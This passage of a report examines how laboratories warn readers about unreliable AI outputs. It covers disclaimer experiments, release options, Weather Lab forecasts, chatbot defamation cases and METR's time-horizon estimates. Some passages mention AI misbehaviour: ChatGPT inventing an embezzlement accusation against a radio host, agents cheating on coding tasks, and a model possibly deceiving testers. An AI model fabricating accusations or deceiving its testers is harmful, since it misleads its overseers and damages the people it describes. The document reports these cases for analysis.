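| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

The disclaimer worked best on the LSAT questions. People given the plain advice were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad, and the disclaimer raised this ratio to 1.62. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, but the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so one such result is weak evidence. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

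With shading or with the answer withheld, people followed even less of the bad LSAT advice, but they also seem to have followed less of the good advice. By the formula from the bug reports, shading would improve decisions only if less than about 56% of the advice were good, and withholding the answer only if less than about 70% were. These limits are rough because the drops in following good advice could be due to chance. None of the three methods significantly changed how well participants did on either task.

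People also tended to misjudge their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. A laboratory therefore shouldn't take readers' confidence as a sign that a warning has worked.

A stronger instruction to be sceptical may not help. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a second session, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, steadily worsened until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. Everyone was told that the AI was generally good but could make mistakes, and half were also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

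Both groups did better with the AI than alone. On a scale of how well people told the two categories apart, the sceptical group improved by 0.85 and the other group by 0.89, a difference well within the margin of error. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained slightly less from it (1.4 against 1.5), a difference unlikely to be chance. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction worsened performance, but the overall figures don't support so strong a claim. The instruction did slightly reduce the benefit of good advice, and it gave no clear protection against bad advice, which is the same problem as with the bug reports.

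Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, report a better result. Their participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. Depending on the group, the AI was right for 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

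People who did not know how bad the 20% adviser was switched to its guesses often enough to end up less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew avoided this loss. The 60% adviser made people more accurate, and they relied on it about equally, whether or not they knew its accuracy. People had expected the AI to be better at spotting lies than the two weaker advisers were, so learning an adviser's accuracy corrected a mistaken belief. This helped them decide how much to trust the adviser overall, but gave them no way to tell which of its guesses were wrong.

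### Choosing the words and where to put them

Orchinik and Rand compared a general warning with a specific one that also disclosed which side the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced the shift in people's views by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. This is no sign that the detail helped, though the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Ibrahim and colleagues found no benefit from adding a description of the harms of flattery to their label.

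Extra detail therefore has no proven value on its own. The argument for specific warnings is that a general warning applies equally to every output, so it gives readers no reason to reject one and keep another. Naming the conditions in which the tool fails, as OpenAI did for short passages, would help readers decide which outputs to doubt. This argument is plausible but unproven, because none of these experiments tested such a warning.

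**A standing notice or a status label on each output.** A single notice covering all the outputs has the same weakness as a general warning. Labels on individual outputs can do better if based on real information. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that fact-checkers' labels on particular false claims reduce belief in those claims and sharing of them. The red shading that Bo and colleagues tried was also specific to each output, marking words that the model was unlikely to choose. But an unlikely word is not necessarily part of a false statement, and the participants did not know how the researchers had decided what to shade.

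A status label such as "one mathematician has read this proof" records an actual check, so it should be more useful than shading, but these experiments did not test such labels. A publisher who labels only some outputs should explain what a missing label means, or readers may assume that the unlabelled outputs are sound.

Experiments have not settled whether a warning works better before or after the output. The warning that reduced political persuasion came before the conversation, and the disclaimer that helped with the LSAT questions came after the advice. Todkar found no significant effect of position, but the survey was too small and its measure too poor to be conclusive. For published results, it is safer to put the warning first or include the limit in the claim itself, since editors often drop a separate caveat.

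Readers can also judge the case themselves before they see the output. Bo and colleagues note that answering first may make people think harder even without a warning. A university could ask teachers to write down what they think of an essay before they open a detector's report.

A number is most useful when readers expect the tool to be much better than it is, as the game-show participants did. Evidence is divided on whether it matters how the number is framed. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005) in which people used an automated aid differently depending on whether they had read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song later found that either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than no figure, and that the framing made no difference. Stating the error rate is a sensible default, since it takes no extra work and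 may help. For someone who receives a flag, the relevant error rate is the share of flags that are wrong, not the false positive rate.

Many warnings also ask people to check the output. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly, and recorded the web pages they visited. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but this was not true of ordinary web search. Asking readers to verify may therefore do little for those who most need to. A publisher can at least make checking easier, for example by linking each flag to the passage that triggered it.

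### Expert readers and repeated exposure

These experiments did not test professionals working in their own field. A mathematician reading an AI-written proof can check more than a crowdworker can, and has a reputation to lose by accepting a bad one. Bo and colleagues' participants could earn at most 26 cents for correct answers. But professionals may also be busier, and wording can still sway them. Physicians are more likely to choose surgery when they see its survival rate instead of its death rate, according to studies that Vicente and Matute cite. The mixed response to boxed drug warnings also suggests that experts may not follow a warning even if they understand it.

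The experiments also reveal little about habituation, in which people gradually stop responding to something they see repeatedly. Participants typically saw one warning or banner in a session lasting minutes. Bo and colleagues showed each person only four pieces of advice, and they caution that their disclaimer might stop working once users learn to ignore it.

The tissue experiments offer limited evidence about how long a warning's effect lasts. In the third experiment, people who had read the general warning copied more of the AI's mistakes in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first half. In the first experiment, however, the group that had read "20% wrong" stayed about equally cautious throughout. Participants read the warning only once, so the experiments tested whether they kept it in mind. Seeing it every day could have quite a different effect.

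Laboratories that release results in bulk need to account for habituation. If OpenAI had put an identical notice on each of its 722 manuscripts, anyone working through them would probably have stopped reading it early on. Bo and colleagues suggest varying a disclaimer or showing it only where errors are most likely. Status labels vary by design, but readers may start to ignore them too if nearly all of them are the same. A laboratory could measure habituation with regular users who consent to a test, by adding a few outputs it knows to be wrong and tracking how many of these the users accept over several weeks.

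### A vague warning rewritten

A typical warning for the invented cheating detector described earlier would be:

> These results are AI-generated and may contain errors. Please verify important information.

This would be equally true of a tool that was wrong once in a thousand flags. It also leaves readers to guess what to verify, how, and which uses are safe. A more specific version, using the detector's invented test results, might be:

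> This tool picks out transcripts for a person to read. About 7 in 10 of its flags are wrong. In a test on 1,000 transcripts, 95 of its 135 flags were false alarms, and it missed 10 of the 50 transcripts in which the agent had cheated. If cheating is rarer in your transcripts, the share of false alarms will probably be larger. A flag alone is not enough to accuse anyone, and the number of flags is not a reliable estimate of how often an agent cheats. We have tested the tool only on coding tasks in English.

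The first two sentences can stand alone if a journalist or a database has no room for the rest. They describe what the tool can safely be used for and give the chance that a flag is wrong. The later sentences cover the two misuses the laboratory can foresee and let readers check whether their own transcripts resemble those in the test.

Each flagged transcript would also carry a status label. At first this would be "Flagged by the tool; nobody has read this transcript". After a review it might become "One reviewer has read this transcript and agrees that the agent cheated". Readers could then trust reviewed flags more than unreviewed ones, which the vague warning doesn't let them do.

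Nobody has tested this wording, and it could fail in any of the ways described above. The laboratory could randomly assign readers to the vague or the specific version and ask them to judge a mixture of right and wrong flags. If each reader judged one wrong flag, the laboratory would need about 170 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong flags from 60% to 45%. It should also count how many right flags the same readers accept, because if both rates fell by the same amount, the new wording would only have made people more distrustful.

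## Choosing whether to withhold, share with a few or publish openly

Some readers will rely on wrong outputs even when the warning has been well tested. A laboratory can limit the damage by controlling who receives the outputs and how much detail they include. It has several options between withholding the outputs and publishing them in full.

### Five release routes

| Route | What it gains | What it costs | Who pays |
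|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the outputs internal | No outsider can misuse them | Errors that only outsiders would notice remain, and correct outputs go unused | People whom the correct outputs would have helped |
| Share them with named checkers | Experts can find errors before the public relies on the outputs | Checkers may be slow, too few or too close to the laboratory | The checkers, unless the laboratory pays them, and everyone who has to wait |
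| Publish totals but no individual verdicts | The public learns the overall pattern, and nobody faces an accusation based on a single verdict | Outsiders cannot check individual cases | Anyone who acts on a wrong total |
| Publish with a status label on each output | Readers can tell checked outputs from unchecked ones | Somebody has to do the checks and keep the labels current | Mainly the laboratory |
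| Publish everything | The largest number of people can use and check the outputs | Wrong outputs spread along with the right ones | People who rely on a wrong output, or whom it describes |

A laboratory can use these routes in sequence, for example by sharing outputs with named checkers first and publishing them with labels once the checkers have finished. The checkers need a deadline and permission to publish what they find, because otherwise the laboratory can ignore them.

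A laboratory should also correct totals for the tool's error rates before publishing them. It should avoid publishing totals for very small groups, since reporting that a detector flagged nine essays in a class of ten amounts to accusing almost everyone in the class.

### The arguments for and against early release

Developers tend to test a tool on the cases they have thought of. Outsiders bring other cases, and sometimes a better idea of what the tool should do, as the Michigan researchers did when they tested Epic's sepsis model. Early release also gives people time to prepare, since a rough forecast three days before a storm is more useful than a validated one after it. If a laboratory withholds a worrying result, such as signs that its model deceives testers, outsiders can't challenge its judgement of how serious the result is, and the only people making that judgement have a commercial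 interest in the answer.

On the other side, an AI tool can produce a thousand bug reports overnight, and a programmer may need hours to check each one. A laboratory that publishes them unchecked gets credit for the right ones while other people spend time finding the wrong ones, so it has little reason to hold back. Warnings do not solve this, and the people harmed are often not the ones who read them, such as a student whose teacher ignored the notice. Corrections may also come too late, as the retraction of the preprint comparing the coronavirus with HIV did, and many users may ignore them, as with Epic's improved sepsis model. If a month of checking would have removed most of the errors, publishing early saved a month but released mistakes that may last for years.

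Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether outsiders can find the errors before people act on them. A programmer can often reproduce a reported bug the same day, but a teacher may never learn who wrote an essay. Waiting also does more harm with some outputs than others, since a storm forecast is useless after the storm but a correct proof will still be correct next month.

### A break-even calculation

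Some simple arithmetic shows how good the outputs and the checking have to be. Suppose a share p of the outputs is right. Each right output that people use brings a benefit b, and each wrong one does harm h. Readers catch a share w of the wrong outputs before using them. Release then does more good than harm when

p × b > (1 − p) × (1 − w) × h.

If b = 1 and h = 20, one wrong output does as much harm as 20 right ones do good. With these values, if 90% of outputs are right, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 2 × (1 − w), so readers must catch more than 55% of the wrong outputs. If only 24% are right, as with the flags from OpenAI's classifier when one essay in ten was AI-written, readers must catch more than 98%.

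The table gives the share of wrong outputs that readers must catch for other values, with b = 1.

| Share of outputs that are right | h = 1 | h = 5 | h = 20 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 68% | 94% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 50% | Any above 0% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | None | None | 55% | 91% |
| 99% | None | None | None | 1% |

The laboratory can catch some of the errors itself. If its reviewers removed nine in ten of the wrong outputs from the batch that was 24% right, without losing any right ones, 76% of the remaining outputs would be right. At h = 20, readers would then have to catch only 84% of the remaining errors.

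The formula assumes that people use every right output, which overstates the benefit. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw a disclaimer still followed 44% of the bad advice and only 71% of the good advice. If readers treated a batch that was 90% right in the same way, they would catch 56% of the errors, just over the required 55%. But the release would still do more harm than good, because the benefit per output would fall from 0.9 to 0.64 and the harm would be 0.88.

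It also leaves out the effort of checking. With 90% of outputs right and readers catching 80% of the wrong ones, the benefit is 0.9 per output and the harm 0.4. If the burden of checking exceeds 0.5 per output, it cancels the whole gain. The laboratory may not notice, because others do the checking. Large batches make this worse. If the available experts can check 50 outputs a month and the laboratory releases 500, they can catch only about a tenth of the errors in the first month, unless they know which outputs are most likely to be wrong.

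Outputs may also depend on each other. If a mathematician builds on ten independent results that are each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. If all ten rest on the same unproved lemma, they could all fail at once, a risk that the average doesn't show.

The formula compares release with never releasing, but the laboratory's real alternative is often to release a better-checked version later. It should therefore compare the gain from publishing now with the gain from publishing later. The formula also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. A university might catch many cheats with a detector, but that does not compensate an honest student who is punished because of it.

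### Weather Lab

Google opened Weather Lab, a website with live predictions from its experimental AI weather models, on June 12, 2025. The newest model produced 50 scenarios for a tropical cyclone, up to 15 days ahead. Google DeepMind's announcement, *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), called the site a research tool and said that the models were still under development and that the predictions "are not official warnings". It gave readers a better source for those, their national weather service, which OpenAI could not do for a teacher with a flagged essay.

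DeepMind published its model's predictions openly and also shared them with named testers, including the US National Hurricane Center, Britain's Met Office and a television weather specialist. A team at Colorado State University found the model at least as good as the best existing ones, but wanted to confirm this with real-time forecasts during the 2025 season. DeepMind also let anyone download more than two years of past predictions to evaluate.

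NHC forecasters could see the live predictions, but the centre tested the AI models with its partners before using any for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. It then used them alongside its other forecasting tools. Its parent agency, NOAA, announced that the centre also has a research agreement with Google to evaluate new models quickly and give feedback.

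KVIA reported that in October 2025 the DeepMind model made forecasters unusually confident that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, about three days before it struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm. Hogsett also cited Melissa as a success for the AI models, but cautioned against judging a tool by one storm and noted that traditional models had done better in other cases.

Every year the centre scores its forecasts against each storm's actual path. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts for 2025 with the average of DeepMind's scenarios for the same storms and times. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

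| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic had an error 18% smaller than the official forecasts. Its five-day forecasts had a slightly larger error than the official ones in the Atlantic but a 22% smaller error in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind did less well on wind speed, roughly matching the official forecasts in the Atlantic and doing worse at every time range in the eastern Pacific.

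The five-day averages come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. Many of these were for the same few storms, so the averages are less certain than they would be with that many independent forecasts. The DeepMind model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. NHC forecasters could see DeepMind's predictions, so some of the official forecasts' accuracy may have come from the AI.

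Live scoring also added to what DeepMind's own tests had shown. In those tests, on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storms' actual positions than those of the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The NHC tables include the European centre's single-run model instead of that ensemble, so the comparison is loose. In the Atlantic in 2025, that model's five-day error was 174.5 nautical miles, almost the same as DeepMind's. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 136.1 nautical miles, much larger than DeepMind's.

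NHC treats its early scores as provisional too. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) called their findings preliminary and promised the full report for the spring, and it came out on March 30, 2026.

DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. Through September 6, its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and a weighted blend of several models did better than both. These results cover part of the season, and the Atlantic had only one hurricane all year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).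 NHC will publish its full scores in spring 2027 if it keeps to the previous year's timetable.

An official forecast can be a better basis for an evacuation than raw predictions with a smaller average error. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest track error overall, but its predictions jumped around from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, since emergency managers can't keep reversing an evacuation order. Someone who followed Weather Lab directly would not have had that consistency.

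Users could not have told from the word "experimental" which AI model to trust for which purpose. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European centre's own AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill on wind speed. A forecast has skill if its error is smaller than that of a simple baseline, which for hurricanes is a projection from the storm's recent behaviour and past storms. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the wind-speed error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single run, so a useful label would have included a warning that the ensemble's wind speeds were still unreliable.

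Weather Lab had advantages that most AI releases lack. Its forecasts could be checked against the actual weather within days, an independent agency scored them, and the public had official forecasts to follow in the meantime. The scores are strong evidence that DeepMind's forecasts were good, but they don't show whether the notice worked, because they don't measure what visitors to the site did.

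### What a disclaimer does in law

A disclaimer may also affect whether a publisher is liable for a false output. The main rulings so far concern defamation in chatbot answers and AI search summaries, and they reach different conclusions.

The journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a real lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, but after more queries it produced a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia (*Walters v. OpenAI*), and the court ruled for the company in May 2025.

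*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. On the first point, the court relied on the disclaimers Riehl had seen and on his experience of ChatGPT making things up. According to AEI, an American think tank, the court also noted more specific warnings from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

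The disclaimers also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the court counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users in its favour, and rejected the argument that releasing a tool known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Walters had compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who repeats a story while admitting it may be untrue, and argued that a few disclaimers should not be enough to escape liability (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025)).

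The ruling gives other publishers limited reassurance. According to Goldman's blog, the case is too weak to teach much, because the only reader disbelieved the accusation and Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages. Tedone suggests that disclaimers may count for less as people come to trust AI more. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger claim. It sued Google after an AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota courts.

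On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich took a stricter view, holding that AI Overviews are Google's own content and that the company is directly liable for false statements in them (LG München I, 2026). It granted an interim injunction to a publishing house that an overview had wrongly linked to subscription scams (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to DW, the judges rejected this, finding that the overview gave readers no sign that its content might be unreliable. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

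The two rulings apply different law, but they also differ on the facts. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, some about the document he was asking about. The Munich court found no warning in the overview itself, and did not consider general public awareness that AI makes mistakes to be enough.

American courts have not yet decided how far disclaimers protect a publisher when readers believe the output. In January 2026 Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's *Google* (2026)). It also pointed to a disclaimer when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware over false statements by its AI tools. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss that case on July 24, relying on established defamation law and the low standard a complaint has to meet at that stage, without ruling on the new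 questions about AI. Starbuck alleges that he told Google about the problem several times from 2023 onward and that the false statements continued. A general disclaimer would probably protect a publisher less if it already knew a particular statement was false.

None of these cases involved a laboratory that deliberately published a batch of provisional outputs. Such a laboratory would have chosen to publish each statement, so it might find it harder than a chatbot's operator to deny responsibility. Under the reasoning in *Walters*, a disclaimer also matters because it warns the person reading the output, and people who see a verdict reposted without the disclaimer don't get that warning.

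### Limits built into the tool

ChatGPT's initial refusal to answer Riehl gave more protection than a disclaimer could, because it contained no accusation for him to believe or doubt. That protection ended when the tool answered his later queries. A tool that consistently refuses inputs outside its tested range prevents wrong outputs that a warning would leave readers to catch.

Suppose a tool receives 100 inputs. It is right on 95% of the 80 that resemble its test cases, and on half of the other 20. Overall, 86% of its outputs are right, and at h = 20 readers must catch more than 69% of the errors for release to do more good than harm. If the tool refuses the 20 unfamiliar inputs, it loses 10 right answers and 10 of its 14 wrong ones. Of the outputs that remain, 95% are right, and readers need to catch just over 5% of the errors.

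OpenAI's classifier gave no verdict on texts below a minimum length. The company could also have withheld the verdict "possibly AI-written", which gave teachers little information but could still make them suspicious. Similarly, the operator of a river gauge could stop publishing flow figures while ice makes them unreliable.

These limits are also imperfect. A tool may fail to detect an unfamiliar input, and users can get around a simple rule, for example by padding a short text to reach the minimum length. The laboratory can tighten the rule while it runs the tool on its own servers, but not once people have downloaded the tool or a file of its outputs. It therefore has to remove out-of-range outputs from a file before publishing it.

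## Publishing early evaluation results

A laboratory can delete doubtful verdicts from a file before publishing it. But an evaluation result is often a single number that summarizes hundreds of tests, so the evaluator has to publish the doubts along with it.

The best-known number of this kind is the time horizon, introduced in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's graph of time horizons against model release dates shows exponential growth. METR has published its method, data and mistakes, so outsiders can judge what conclusions the graph supports.

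### How METR computes a time horizon

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
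3. The model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

   p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

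The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the predicted success rate is 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Real models have shown a shallower decline. In March 2026 the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 12-hour figure would badly mislead anyone who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time.

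"Half the time" is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, passed every attempt on around a third of tasks, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some tasks.

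### An interval from two hours to twenty

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, one of the graph's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR computes the interval by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of the tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, refits the curve, and does this many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks, and a handful of them can shift the curve substantially. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

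That January, METR described other limits besides wide intervals. The table combines its main cautions with answers from its results page and applies them to a model with a five-hour horizon.

| What a reader might conclude | Why the figure does not support it |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for five hours | The hours are a person's working time, and models usually finish much faster |
| People can hand it any task shorter than five hours | It often fails such tasks, and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more |
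| It would do as well at other kinds of work | METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen |
| It can do five hours of an experienced employee's job | METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it timed were new to them |
| Doubling the horizon doubles the work AI can automate | The remaining failures may be more complex and take people longer to fix |
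| It is better than a model with a horizon 10% shorter | The uncertainty is much larger than the difference |

The author still trusted the long-run trend, in which the horizon had doubled every six to seven months, and thought its slope mattered more than any one model's figure. METR was thus confident in using the graph to show the trend but doubtful about using it to measure individual models.

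### The March 2026 correction

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been maximising the fit to the data minus a penalty for large values of β, the steepness of the curve, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

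In a note published later that month, METR (2026) tested how much other choices mattered. It focused on Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to those choices because it had the longest horizon at the time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (the corrected fit) | 12 hours |
| Treat every task longer than 8 hours as taking 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Pretend that the model passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
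| Adjust for random errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in the times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Oddly, better performance on short tasks would reduce the horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitting software flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's figure for long tasks therefore depended partly on occasional failures on short ones.

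Almost all of the difference between the results with and without the public tasks came from a few AI research tasks at which Opus 4.6 was especially good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised their solutions.

All these figures lie within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of that interval is above 12 hours, but every change in the table lowers the estimate. A reader who saw only the interval would not have known that correcting the likely errors in the analysis would mostly lower the estimate. The adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain, and METR warned readers not to put much weight on it.

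Changing the definition makes a far larger difference. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the curve for METR's human contractors. This gave Claude a horizon of about 845,000 years, because the model had nearly caught up with the contractors and the two curves barely crossed. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. METR's definition is much more stable, but either number could be called a "time horizon".

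### How people used the graph

Nguyen and Fithian recount that The New York Times compared the growth in time horizons to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip, and called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They also write that the graph helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 forecast, described METR's benchmark as the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

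Some of these uses were closer than others to the claims METR was willing to defend. Forecasters who extend the long-run trend rely on its slope, but extrapolating far ahead adds assumptions. In the AI Futures model, for example, changing one poorly known setting, for how fast growth accelerates, can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Commentators who react to the latest data point rely on the least certain part of the graph.

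Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the latest results as moving the mood "from feverish to panicked". The story appeared on February 25, five days after METR added Opus 4.6 and six days before METR corrected the fitting mistake.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, handled the same result more carefully in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she decided that her software engineering forecasts had been too conservative. She told readers that she did not take the specific number literally, explained why long tasks made it noisy, and gave the interval. But she had inside knowledge of the method that most of the graph's audience lacked.

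One of the graph's authors told MIT Technology Review that hype would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. This may be true of the long explanations on METR's website, as it was of the MIT researchers' page of questions about their ChatGPT study. It is a weaker excuse for leaving the interval out of a headline or an image, because if the interval were included there, people would have to remove it deliberately.

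### Whether the trend survives the errors

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that people should stop using the graph altogether. One objection was that the tasks are artificial. On the messier half, which are more like real work, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time.

Witkin mainly criticized METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited contractors mostly through its staff's professional network, timed about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour with bonuses for speed. METR's own engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on a few problems from METR's software. If a specialist needs one hour for a task that takes a contractor five, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much specialist labour the model can replace.

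METR did not comment on the article, but it argued in its original paper that even if the absolute measurements were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still predict that within a decade AI agents will complete many software tasks that now take people days or weeks. The arithmetic supports this if every estimate of how long people take is wrong by the same factor, because the whole trend line then moves up or down without changing its slope.

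Witkin replied that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. If METR measured a rise from 1 hour to 16 hours over two years, that would be four doublings, or one every six months. But if the one-hour tasks were timed correctly and specialists could do the sixteen-hour tasks in eight hours, there would have been only three doublings, or one every eight months. METR's intervals would not reflect this error, because the bootstrap treats the human times as exact.

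*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, tested part of this objection. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the results widened the intervals for individual models by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, so not every correction makes the models look weaker. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

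ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, a practice that could affect the doubling time. METR's January note raises the related concern that most of the longest tasks have no measured human times. If METR systematically misjudged the length of these tasks, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found another complication when they estimated how difficult each task was for AI models and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

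Witkin is right that the hours are a poor measure of what a model can do in somebody's job. But the claim that we can learn almost nothing from the graph goes too far, because the growth rate has held up under most of the errors people have been able to test.

### The November 2026 update

METR had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough, and in May it added a notice to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on a new set with longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons, the length of tasks that models can finish, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than the old trend, which according to Cotra implied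 a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

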